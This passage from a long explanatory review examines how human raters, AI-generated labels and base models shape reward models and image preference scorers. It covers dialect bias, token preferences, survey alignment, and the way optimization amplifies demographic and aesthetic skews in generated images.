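| Code | 21.9% | United States 25.3%, India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4% |
| Languages other than English | 19.9% | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0% |

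The annotator pool is less international than its 77 countries suggest. About 85% of the annotators for the general and science tasks, which supply 58% of the pairs, were in three English-speaking countries. The last group of tasks covers 13 languages, but not Arabic, Hindi or any African language. Chinese accounts for 30% of that group.

Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments closest to one another, dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average. If five annotators answer −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3, the rule keeps 2, 2 and 3, and the dataset records a clear preference for the second answer, although two of the five people preferred the first.

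Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and attribute it partly to this filtering. The figure therefore describes only the judgments kept after filtering, and is much weaker evidence of how often specialists agree.

The contractor may also have affected the ratings. Annotators at Scale AI mostly chose "better", while those at Translated more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, although the two companies also worked on different prompts.

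### How Skywork turned a few people's judgments into 26 million labels

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a series of eight reward models whose training data extend a small amount of human judgment to millions of comparisons. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and trained the models on 26 million of them. Over 95% of the 40 million are in English, and in more than 99% a language model wrote the prompt, the answers or both.

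Fewer than 20 people did the human part of the labelling, and some of them were the paper's own authors. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than 0.5% of the training data. (Elsewhere Liu and colleagues say only that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human checking, which would be at most 2%.)

The work started from 80,000 comparisons that Skywork had used for its earlier models. According to Wang and colleagues, that collection drew on several older datasets, including HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3. So the starting data probably included some judgments by NVIDIA's annotators.

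It then went as follows:

1. Language models wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how controversial it was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge this particular pair.
2. The human annotators corrected these notes for a small set of pairs and chose the better answer. They could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves.
3. Several language models labelled many more pairs. Each prompt included up to eight similar pairs that people had already labelled.
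4. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the language models' labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for new pairs resembling its mistakes. They went through this cycle eight times.
5. For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, reward models and language models decided which existing labels to keep and which to reverse. No people took part.

Liu and colleagues tested the method by relabelling the human-checked pairs in four ways and counting how often the new label matched the old one.

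| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

In the table, guided language models match the original labels more closely than people do. But the people who made those labels had used language models to help them, which gives an advantage to any method that combines human and model judgment. The table is therefore good evidence that Skywork's method can copy its annotators' judgments, but weak evidence that other people would agree with them.

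The method also avoids disagreement. Annotators worked first on objective, uncontroversial pairs and threw out those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues did this because their reward models tended to learn superficial features, such as formatting, when trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences. They admit that following set guidelines may leave out minority preferences.

The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model averages 88.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model. Liu and colleagues note that the pairs in several of these benchmarks have a strong preference signal, which suits a model trained mostly on clear cases. The average is much less informative about how well the model would score political essays or condolence letters.

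### Whose judgment an AI label carries

Skywork's language models were given examples labelled by people, but the ratings in UltraFeedback, a dataset from October 2023, come from OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of people. Its creators used the ratings to train a reward model called UltraRM.

Human judgment still influences UltraFeedback's ratings. The researchers who wrote the prompt decided which qualities GPT-4 should look for, and GPT-4 had learned to interpret words such as "helpful" partly from people OpenAI paid to compare answers. Anyone can read the prompt, but OpenAI keeps those comparisons private, so developers who train on UltraFeedback rely partly on human judgments that nobody outside OpenAI can examine.

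Skywork's labels are even harder to trace, because the company used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta and others. Liu and colleagues combined the models' votes so that none had too much influence. This should help with a bias peculiar to one model but won't remove biases they all share, and they may share several because companies train them on much of the same web text.

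Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to rate its own answers, and those of models trained to imitate it, above others. This bias can also affect tests of reward models. RewardBench used GPT-4 to decide which answer was better for some of its harder chat prompts, so a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels has an advantage on those prompts. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival dataset with human labels, but this objection doesn't depend on their motives.

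Reward models can also mistake style for quality. The RM-Bench benchmark tests this with pairs in which the worse answer has the more impressive style. According to Wang and colleagues, the best model they found in earlier results was right on only 56.1% of these hard pairs, where guessing would get 50%, and on 70.1% of the whole benchmark. Better data can evidently reduce this bias a great deal, since their own best reward model reached 82.4% overall and Skywork's reached 96.0%.

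*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study that found reward models give longer answers higher scores, and a 2024 study that found they give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. Human raters may also prefer long, confident answers, so these biases don't necessarily come from AI labels.

Developers of image generators have also begun to use AI judges, in this case vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. As described earlier, one team had Google's Gemini 3 Flash compare generated images, and Pan trained the illustration scorer SILVA on an OpenAI model's rankings. The judgments again come from whoever wrote the prompt, from the judge's training, and from the company's raters. They also depend on how accurately the judge recognizes what is in a picture, which depends on the images and captions it was trained on.

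The order of the options can sway judges of text as well as images. Skywork put its answers in random order, which stops a judge from favouring one side overall but leaves individual labels wrong. Judging every pair in both orders, as the Gemini team did, reveals the pairs on which the judge picked whatever came first, but it takes twice as many judgments. People seem less affected by order. Their average judgment on HelpSteer3's scale from −3 to 3 was −0.003.

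### African American English

Mire and colleagues tested whether 17 reward models treat African American English differently from what they call White Mainstream English. They took 1,843 RewardBench items, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and rewrote all the text using fixed rules. Some rules changed the grammar, so that "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Others changed the spelling to reflect pronunciation.

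All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the rewriting. The drop averaged four percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of them. On the question about the PIN, one model correctly preferred a refusal before the rewriting, but afterwards it preferred an answer that gave the PIN as "1234".

The researchers also compared the scores of the same answer in both dialects. Every model scored the African American English version lower, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, a moderate to large gap.

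The result was different for 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets in African American English paired with translations into mainstream English. Nine of the models favoured African American English, six favoured mainstream English, and two showed no significant preference.

The rewriting rules may explain much of the difference. Students who spoke the dialect rated the results of the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. One rewritten answer contains the word "uploat". A reward model that penalizes odd spelling would give such text a low score whatever the dialect. The test with tweets has a different problem, because it gave the models no prompt and they were trained to score answers to prompts. Mire and colleagues could separate dialect from spelling by adding a similar number of misspellings to the mainstream text and checking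 whether its scores fall as far.

In a third test, all 17 models preferred answers in standard English even when the prompt was in African American English. This isn't clearly a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less desirable when it used the dialect than when it used standard English. Some users would surely disagree, and a single score can't suit both groups.

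Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the datasets behind these models, which they offer as a partial explanation for the drop in accuracy. Even fair raters couldn't have taught a reward model much about the dialect if they hardly ever saw it, so these results don't show that the raters were prejudiced.

### The words that score highest and lowest

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined ten reward models without choosing test cases in advance. They used each model to score every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, either a word or part of one. Models built on Llama have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma have about 256,000.

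Two of the ten are the Gemma and Llama models mentioned at the start, which gave their highest scores to "Love" and "Freedom" respectively. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model mostly to fragments of computer code.

Both also gave very low scores to names for groups of people. The Llama model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, lower than the one for "jihadists", and "blacks" was among the Gemma model's two dozen lowest-scoring tokens. Christian and colleagues think such words appear disproportionately in answers that raters rejected as unsafe, so the model learns to score the word itself low. This resembles the problem Jigsaw found in Perspective's training data.

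A low rank doesn't necessarily reflect a value judgment, though. "Pathologist" was also among the Gemma model's lowest tokens, presumably not because raters disliked pathologists. Names for groups of people aren't sensible answers to this question either, so they could rank low because they are irrelevant. But irrelevance alone wouldn't explain why the model ranked "homosexuals" below almost every fragment of code.

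Some preferences probably have little to do with raters. Most of the models tended to score common words higher than rare ones. When Christian and colleagues accounted for how positive or negative each word is, the pattern remained in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question and in eight for the question about the worst thing ever. They suspect it comes from the underlying language models, which learn to predict common words more often.

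The 2025 study did not establish how much the base model matters. Reward models with the same base ranked words more similarly, but their closeness on RewardBench could explain most of that added similarity. After the researchers accounted for it, the effect of the base model was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

### Separating the base model from the raters

In 2026, Christian and colleagues returned to the question, asking 54 versions of it and using lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency" (achieving one's own goals) or "communion" (relationships with others). In answer to the positive versions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On average, five of the ten top-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models were communion words and none were agency words. For the Llama-based models,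 the averages were 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The same difference already existed in the language models before anyone turned them into reward models. To find the words on which Llama and Gemma differ most, the researchers calculated

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives a word as its answer, and q is the probability that Llama does. The first part of the formula makes the score small if neither model is likely to give the word. The second part is positive if Llama is more likely than Gemma to give it.

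Suppose Gemma gives the answer "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama gives it 60% of the time. The score is the average probability, 0.325, times the difference in logarithms, 2.48, or about 0.81. A meaningless token with a probability of one in a billion for Gemma and one in a million for Llama has a larger difference in logarithms, 6.9, but its score is only about 0.000003. Without the average probability in the formula, such tokens would fill the top of the list.

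In the results for two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller Llama and Gemma models, and the gap tended to grow with size.

When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama base models, preference training moved the two closer together. The Gemma version raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama version did the same for communion words such as "families". But with Skywork's earlier dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the rankings settled after roughly a third of the training, and a gap remained between them.

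Training on more comparisons reduced the gap, though perhaps not with every training method. Two reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still showed a striking gap. That team's method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved the base model's preferences too.

This is the best evidence so far that raters can't be responsible for everything a reward model favours, but it doesn't measure what they did contribute. The researchers found little difference between using two datasets with no comparisons in common, though neither dataset represents a distinct group of people. An experiment to measure the raters' contribution would use one base model and one set of answers, with several groups of raters. The work on selecting and weighting raters mentioned at the start comes closer to this, although it compared finished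 language models.

### Comparing rewards with opinion surveys

Another approach is to ask reward models survey questions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven of them questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and had each model score every possible answer. The models included UltraRM and three from OpenAssistant. Elle turned the scores r into percentages, as if the model were a population giving different answers:

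share for an answer = exp(r of that answer) / (sum of exp(r) over all the answers)

The next step was to measure how far these shares were from those of a group of people. For answers with a natural order, such as "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", the distance is the smallest amount of opinion that would have to move, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. Alignment is then

alignment = 1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)

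averaged over all the questions. Suppose the model's shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, and the group's are 40%, 20% and 40%. Moving 30% of the opinion by two steps gives a distance of 0.6, so the alignment is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7.

The seven models matched some groups better than others. They came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They were also relatively close to people with incomes below $30,000, but further from people with more extreme political views and those in certain religious groups. The order of the groups was similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

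Nothing known about the raters suggests that less educated southerners trained these models. The method of measuring alignment may itself favour certain groups. Suppose a model gives two answers nearly equal scores, so each gets a share of about 50%. Its alignment with an evenly divided group will be perfect, but its alignment with a group that splits 90% to 10% will be only 0.6. People with strong political views probably split more unevenly, so they would appear badly represented by any model whose scores are close together, whichever answers it favoured.

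Reward models differ greatly in how widely their scores vary. Among the ten that Christian and colleagues examined in 2025, the variance ranged from less than 0.001 to 12. A gap of one standard deviation between two answers would become a split of about 51% to 49% for the first model and 97% to 3% for the second. This could also explain why overall alignment in Elle's results depended mostly on which model was tested. Elle could check by calculating the alignment of an imaginary model that gives every answer the same score. If the groups came out in the same order as for the real models, the ranking would be weak evidence of the models' opinions.

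Elle also used a second source of opinions, the PRISM dataset, which records people's backgrounds along with their feedback on chatbots. The dataset was meant to cover a broader sample, but Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that their participants were still disproportionately white, western and educated, and that all of them spoke English. Closely matching the average PRISM participant is therefore not the same as matching the average person.

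Tests on stereotypes avoid the problem with percentages because they depend only on which answer scores highest. In one test, the models scored a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant sentence. UltraRM consistently favoured the stereotype, while several others showed no clear preference. But some of those others gave the irrelevant sentence the top score about as often as either alternative, so their lack of preference may reflect weaker language comprehension. On a separate test, UltraRM was among the most accurate at avoiding unsupported assumptions about people, so it is hard to call it biased in general.

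Finally, Elle tried steering the models toward a particular group's views, for instance by adding a description of a woman before the question. This barely changed their scores, and most models matched the group better without the description. A developer apparently can't correct a reward model just by naming the people it should represent. But Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may follow such instructions better.

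### What companies disclose about their own reward models

Much less is known about the reward models that leading companies use for their own products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. NVIDIA, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and OpenAssistant had all openly released reward models, so Christian and colleagues overgeneralized when they wrote in the 2025 study that no major company or non-profit lab had done so.

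Developers can release a reward model without releasing the judgments it was trained on. For example, the InternLM2 reward models were trained on 2.4 million comparisons that their developers have not released, according to Liu and colleagues.

Companies used to say more about their raters. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which presents DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, reports that all its annotators lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and that 54% were women, 81% were white and 61% were aged 25 to 44. None of the three image-scorer teams published as much about their raters' ethnicity or country.

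Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, some through contractors. So people still supply judgments for these companies' models, but job advertisements don't show who was hired or what instructions they received. The 2022 papers are too old to show this either. Bai and colleagues' pool of workers changed even during their project, and the people who judge answers for Claude today may have little in common with the 20 or so who supplied most of its early data.

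## What happens to a skew when a generator is optimized for the score

Many of the skews described so far are small differences in average score, but optimization can turn them into large changes in what a generator produces. For some methods, a short calculation shows how large the change can get.

### How training enlarges a small gap

When developers train a generator on a reward r, they usually subtract a penalty for leaving the original model. Training then tries to maximize

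average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p₀(x) is the probability that the original generator produces output x, and p(x) is the probability after training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the trained generator's outputs. It is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows as the trained generator differs more from the original. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

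At the best possible p, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. That requires r(x) − β log(p(x)/p₀(x)) to have the same value for every x, and rearranging gives

p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

The sign ∝ means the right-hand side still needs dividing by a constant so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof for a finite set of options.

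Suppose a generator's pictures show two groups of people, and pictures of the second group score 0.2 lower. With a penalty of β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds in favour of the first group by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If the second group started at 50% of the pictures, it falls to 12%, and if it started at 20%, it falls to about 3%. The table shows the same gap with other penalties.

| β | Odds multiplied by | A group at 50% falls to | A group at 20% falls to |
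|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 38% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 27% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 12% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 2% | 0.5% |

The effect of a skew depends only on the ratio of the gap to β, so we can't judge whether a skew is small without knowing how hard a developer will optimize. The scorer's scale matters for the same reason. A gap of 0.2 is minor on the LAION predictor's scale from 1 to 10, but it would be very large for HPSv2.1, whose average rose by only 0.064 in the PixArt-α experiment with unattractive faces.

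The example assumes that all pictures of a group get the same score. If the scores instead follow bell curves of equal width, the multiplier is still 7.4. If the widths differ, the group with more variable scores gains, because training favours the highest scores. With β = 0.1, a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 becomes about 4.5 times as likely relative to one with a standard deviation of 0.1, even if their averages are identical. An audit that compares only average scores would not detect this effect.

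The formula describes the result of training that works perfectly. Developers often stop earlier, which leaves the generator closer to the original. Training can also produce a worse result than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small, the model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and training then tends to settle on a few valid outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pull towards a single outcome to the goal of maximizing average reward; the penalty opposes that pull but doesn't remove it.

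A positive β keeps the probability of anything the original generator could produce above zero. Even so, the group that fell from 20% to 3% would usually be absent from a set of four pictures.

### Filtering and picking the best

A filter's cut-off plays a role similar to that of β. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and the second group's average is half a standard deviation lower. If the cut-off is two standard deviations above the first group's average, 2.3% of the first group passes and 0.6% of the second. If the groups were equal in size, the first would make up about 79% of what passes and the second 21%. With a cut-off at the first group's average, the split would be 62% to 38%.

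Strict filters enlarge a skew more than loose ones. A cut-off of 5 on the LAION predictor kept about a quarter of LAION-5B's English-captioned images, while a cut-off of 6.5 kept about one in 3,800. If ordinary pictures pass at those rates, a group scoring half a standard deviation lower would pass the first cut-off about half as often and the second about one-seventh as often. These estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve, which may not hold so far from the average.

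Best-of-n can reduce a group's share only so far, a limit that training lacks. If every picture of one group scores below every picture of the other, the lower-scoring group is selected only when all n pictures show it. With four pictures, a group that starts at 50% would fall to 6%, and no further unless the developer generates more. The drop is smaller when the two groups' scores overlap.

Filtering can also remove material a generator needs to learn from. Some language models, for example, became worse at predicting text by or about minority groups after researchers lowered the models' toxicity scores. The arithmetic above covers only how often a group appears, not how well the generator depicts it.

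### Sexualized pictures of women

Abdel Magid and colleagues measured what noise optimization does to people in generated pictures. They used three generators that make an image in a single step: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. The method, called ReNO, starts from random noise ε and repeats this update 100 times:

new ε = ε + η ∇[ K(ε) + λ R(G(ε, c), c) ]

G(ε, c) is the picture the generator makes from the noise ε and the prompt c, and R is its score. ∇ is the direction in which the quantity in brackets rises fastest, η sets the size of the step, and λ sets how much the score counts. K keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise.

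For the first experiment, the researchers wrote prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". They varied the person's gender, the racial or ethnic group (six in all), and the object or setting (35 in all), using the same objects for women and men. A classifier sorted each picture into one of four levels of sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and the researchers counted the pictures at every level above "neutral".

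PickScore raised this rate the most, by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men (the paper prints these before-and-after differences as percentages). The largest increase for any pairing of scorer and generator was 25 points, for PickScore with PixArt-α. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. This is a useful check because the classifier may be quicker to flag women's bodies, while the skin measure only compares areas of the picture. Optimizing for ImageReward or the LAION predictor produced a similar gap between women and men on SD-Turbo.

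PickScore's training data are a plausible cause. Kirstain and colleagues warned that some of their prompts and images contained sexual or otherwise unsuitable content that could bias the data. An earlier audit led by Abdel Magid found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. ChatGPT removed some of the sexual content from the prompts for HPS v2, and ImageReward's annotators had instructions to mark down harmful images.

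The effect also appears when developers train a generator's weights. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports more unsuitable images after training on PickScore than after training on HPS v2, even for innocuous prompts, and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) repeats the warning. Neither the noise experiments nor the training experiments show whether the cause was the images Pick-a-Pic's users chose or the prompts they wrote. A scorer could learn to reward bare skin from users who requested a nude and picked the better one, even though that choice doesn't express a general liking for nudity. Retraining PickScore without the sexual prompts would test this.

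### Changes of race and gender

In the second experiment, the prompts named an occupation but gave no other details about the person, for instance "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Abdel Magid and colleagues wanted to start from pictures of different groups, but the generators seldom produced them from such prompts. So the researchers searched for noise that would make the generator produce, for example, a Black female doctor from the doctor prompt. They did this for four racial groups, two genders and 15 occupations, then optimized each picture for a score.

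To classify the people in the generated pictures, they used photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. They averaged the CLIP vectors of the photographs in each of the eight race and gender groups, then assigned each generated picture to the group whose average was most similar to its own vector.

| Scorer | Pictures of non-White people that became White |
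|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Pictures of White people overwhelmingly still showed White people after optimization. Optimizing for ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the pictures first classified as female to male, and optimizing for CLIP changed more than 26%.

These effects are very large, but the starting pictures may have been unusually easy to change. The generators rarely drew a Black female doctor from a neutral prompt, so the search had to find unusual noise, and any further change might push the picture back towards the generator's default. The researchers' control counts against this as a full explanation. When they lowered the scores instead of raising them, non-White people mostly stayed non-White, and with HPS v2 and ImageReward more of the other pictures were classified as Black. A random change of similar size would be a better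 control, because it would show how often pictures drift towards White without a scorer.

The classifier is another weak point. CLIP guided the search for the starting noise and classified the results, and HPS v2 is built on it. Optimizing for a CLIP-based scorer could alter features that CLIP associates with White faces without changing how people would see the face. ImageReward uses a different backbone, BLIP, and still changed 76.1% of the pictures, so this is unlikely to explain most of the result. Abdel Magid and colleagues considered measuring skin tone instead but found it too sensitive to lighting. Asking people to classify a sample of the pictures would avoid both problems.

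The figures also aren't a fair ranking of the scorers. ReNO's default settings multiply the HPS score by 5, ImageReward by 1 and CLIP by 0.01. The weights have to differ because the scorers use different scales, but nothing ensures that the optimization was equally strong for all three. HPS v2 may have changed more pictures than CLIP partly because of its weight.

Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that any developer who uses these scorers for best-of-n, training or filtering applies a demographically skewed filter. Their optimization results don't establish a claim that broad, because they never trained a generator's weights, and a hundred steps along the scorer's gradient can reach pictures that best-of-4 would almost never produce. Their tests of the scores themselves are better evidence for the claim.

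### Scores for matched pictures

Those tests used three collections of pictures in which similar images show people of different races or genders. One contains computer-generated faces, and the other two show people in occupations and everyday settings. The researchers scored each picture against prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person" or "a photo of a nurse", then estimated how much of the score depended on race, gender and the combination of the two.

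Gender affected the scores most for occupations. The scorers tended to give men's faces higher scores for jobs that mostly men hold in the United States, and women's faces higher scores for jobs that mostly women hold. But men's faces also scored higher for a substantial number of the jobs held mostly by women, while women's faces didn't score higher for the jobs held mostly by men. The effect was weaker when the picture included a uniform or a workplace, presumably because these were better evidence of the occupation than the person's gender was.

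HPS v2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest for both flattering and unflattering prompts. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether a picture shows what the prompt describes, ranked White people above Black people for flattering prompts and below them for unflattering ones. VQAScore's pattern looks like a stereotype in how the model connects words with faces, whereas HPS v2 and ImageReward seem to score White faces higher regardless of the prompt.

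Research groups in China built both HPS v2 and ImageReward, and their annotators probably worked there too. If scorers generally rated their makers' own group highest, Asian people should have come first. The source of the rated images could explain the order better. Most came from generators that were trained on western-dominated web data and may have drawn White faces with fewer flaws. Annotators who marked down badly drawn faces would then have trained the scorer to rate White faces higher, even if the annotators had no racial preference.

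The ranking may also depend on the test pictures. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used the generator FLUX to make pictures of people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 everyday activities, with 100 pictures per prompt. They scored the pictures against prompts that didn't mention ethnicity, then turned the scores into shares that would each be 14.3% if the scorer had no preference. The original HPS v2 gave White people the lowest share, about 10%, and Middle Eastern people the highest, about 17%. The later HPSv2.1 gave Latino people the highest share and Black people the lowest.

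Two audits of the same family of scorers reach opposite results on whether the scorers rank White people first or last. Both compare different pictures, so the scorer may be responding to something that happens to vary with ethnicity in one collection, such as lighting or how well the generator drew the face. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their matched pictures also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and background.

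### Skin tone in real and generated photographs

One way around this problem is to change a single feature within one picture. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Mingyang Xu (2026) took 210 photographs of real faces and made six versions of each with lighter or darker skin, leaving every other pixel nearly unchanged. This gave 1,470 images, including the originals. Xu did the same with 54 pictures generated by SDXL, then ran all the images through four scorers, using the prompt "a photo" for those that need one.

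The LAION predictor gave clearly higher scores to darker skin on the generated faces. On the real faces, lightening and darkening the skin both lowered the score. Lighter skin had a slight advantage over darker skin there, about one-sixth the size of the advantage darker skin had on the generated faces.

Xu also simulated best-of-4 selection and measured how far the winners' skin tone shifted beyond what random selection would produce. Xu measured this shift in degrees on a scale dermatologists use for skin lightness, where 26 degrees is about the width of one of the six standard skin types.

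| Scorer | Generated faces | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 26.1° darker | 0.2° lighter (not significant) |
| HPS v2 | 14.3° darker | 4.3° lighter |
| PickScore | 5.2° darker | 3.2° darker |
| ImageReward | 0.2° darker (not significant) | 1.3° darker (not significant) |

Someone who tested only generated faces would have reported a strong preference for dark skin in the LAION predictor and would have been wrong about the direction of HPS v2's skew on real photographs.

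Xu's explanation is that the LAION predictor rewards fidelity to the original picture. To check this, Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. With both the LAION predictor and PickScore, the score fell about as much as it had when the skin was changed, so the loss wasn't specific to skin. The LAION predictor also gave lower scores to pictures with shifted colours or added blur, and blur lowered the score about six times as much as a change of skin tone did. The explanation fits the other scorers less well. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred pictures, and HPS v2 didn't penalize any of the changes.

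The very different results for generated faces are harder to explain. Xu attributes them to other features that vary with skin tone in SDXL's images. But the edits changed only skin tone, on both real and generated faces, so those features can't be the whole explanation. SDXL may have lit its faces too brightly, in which case darkening the skin would have made them look more natural. Xu could test this by comparing the brightness of the unedited real and generated faces.

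Xu correctly states that these results neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues. Race as people perceive it involves hair and facial features as well as skin, and an edit that changes only lightness doesn't turn a Black face into a White one. A scorer could be unaffected by small changes in skin tone and still rank White faces first. Xu's results do contradict the assumption that a preference measured on generated pictures reveals how a scorer rates pictures of real people. That weakens the matched-picture tests, which rely heavily on generated images.

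It weakens the optimization results much less. A developer who picks the best of four SDXL pictures is choosing among generated faces, so a drift of 26 degrees would still affect that developer's users, even if an oddity of SDXL caused it. For a developer who filters real photographs, the figures for real faces, which are small, matter more.

Xu tried a similar test for body shape but concluded that it couldn't measure a preference. Stretching or narrowing a torso distorts the picture, and scores fell as distortion increased (a correlation of −0.40) but were almost uncorrelated with body width (0.004). In a pilot with photographs of 62 athletes, two scorers' ratings seemed to vary with body shape, but the effect disappeared once Xu accounted for height, sex and sport.

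### Requests for unpleasant pictures

The skews above affect details that the prompt left open or that the user probably didn't want changed, but optimization can also work against what a prompt explicitly requests. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested this with deliberately unpleasant images, such as a blurry, badly lit street or a picture with clashing colours. Artists have long used such effects, so an image generator should be able to produce them.

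The researchers took 300 ordinary captions and used a language model to add requests for two to four qualities that people usually dislike. They generated one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite. A vision-language model, whose judgments agreed well with people's, chose which of the two better fitted the rewritten prompt. The researchers checked whether each scorer, given the same prompt, also ranked that picture first. In a second test, they edited pictures of happy people to look angry, afraid or sad, and checked whether each scorer picked the one that matched a prompt for the negative emotion. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

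| Scorer | Unpleasant pictures | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 97 | 96 | 79 | 95 |
| ImageReward | 76 | 55 | 49 | 77 |
| HPS v2 | 57 | 70 | 64 | 88 |
| HPSv3 | 38 | 19 | 32 | 44 |

CLIP was right on 91% of the unpleasant pictures and PickScore on 85%, while HPSv3 scored below the 50% expected from guessing. BLIP, ImageReward's backbone, had no trouble with these prompts, which suggests that ImageReward's errors came from preference training and not from a failure to understand the request. The evidence that preference training caused HPSv3's errors is less direct, because Guo and colleagues didn't test its backbone, Qwen2-VL.

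The instructions to HPSv3's annotators may explain part of its result. Guo and colleagues also blame its filter, which kept new pairs only when nearly all annotators agreed on them. They argue that this removed the pictures that would have revealed unconventional taste. That is plausible, but measuring the filter's contribution would require retraining HPSv3 with the discarded pairs.

To test real photographs, the researchers selected 2,928 pictures with deliberate effects, such as grain or motion blur, from AVA, the photography contest dataset behind the LAION predictor. For each one, they generated a clean picture of the same subject. HPSv3, whose scores mostly range from 0 to 15, rated the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, even though the prompt asked for the effect. Some of this gap may arise because HPSv3 rewards the polished look of AI images, not because it penalizes the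 effects. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.2, while attractive AI images typically score between 10 and 15.

Guo and colleagues also examined generators whose developers had trained the weights on such scores. One was DanceFlux, a version of FLUX trained to raise its HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the unpleasant prompt showed the requested qualities no better than its picture for the ordinary one. It also had trouble with negative emotions. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how clearly a face shows the requested emotion, DanceFlux scored higher than FLUX for happiness (0.61 against 0.50) but lower for anger (0.27 against 0.51). This happened even though the reward included CLIP, which is meant to keep pictures close to the prompt.

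Training on a preference score doesn't always do so much damage. When asked for unpleasant pictures, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore made much prettier ones than the original did, but it didn't leave out the requested qualities significantly more often. FLUX Krea, which its developers tuned to their own taste, followed the unpleasant prompts best among the FLUX models, although it started from a different version of FLUX.

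Guo and colleagues object to generators producing attractive pictures for users who have said they want something else, not to attractive pictures as the default. A developer could reply that most users want attractive pictures, but that only justifies the default. Guo and colleagues' further claim, that such training amounts to "aesthetic authoritarianism", goes beyond the evidence. These results don't suggest that developers meant to suppress unpleasant art, and they could have produced the same failures simply by optimizing too hard.

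### Video generators trained on image scores

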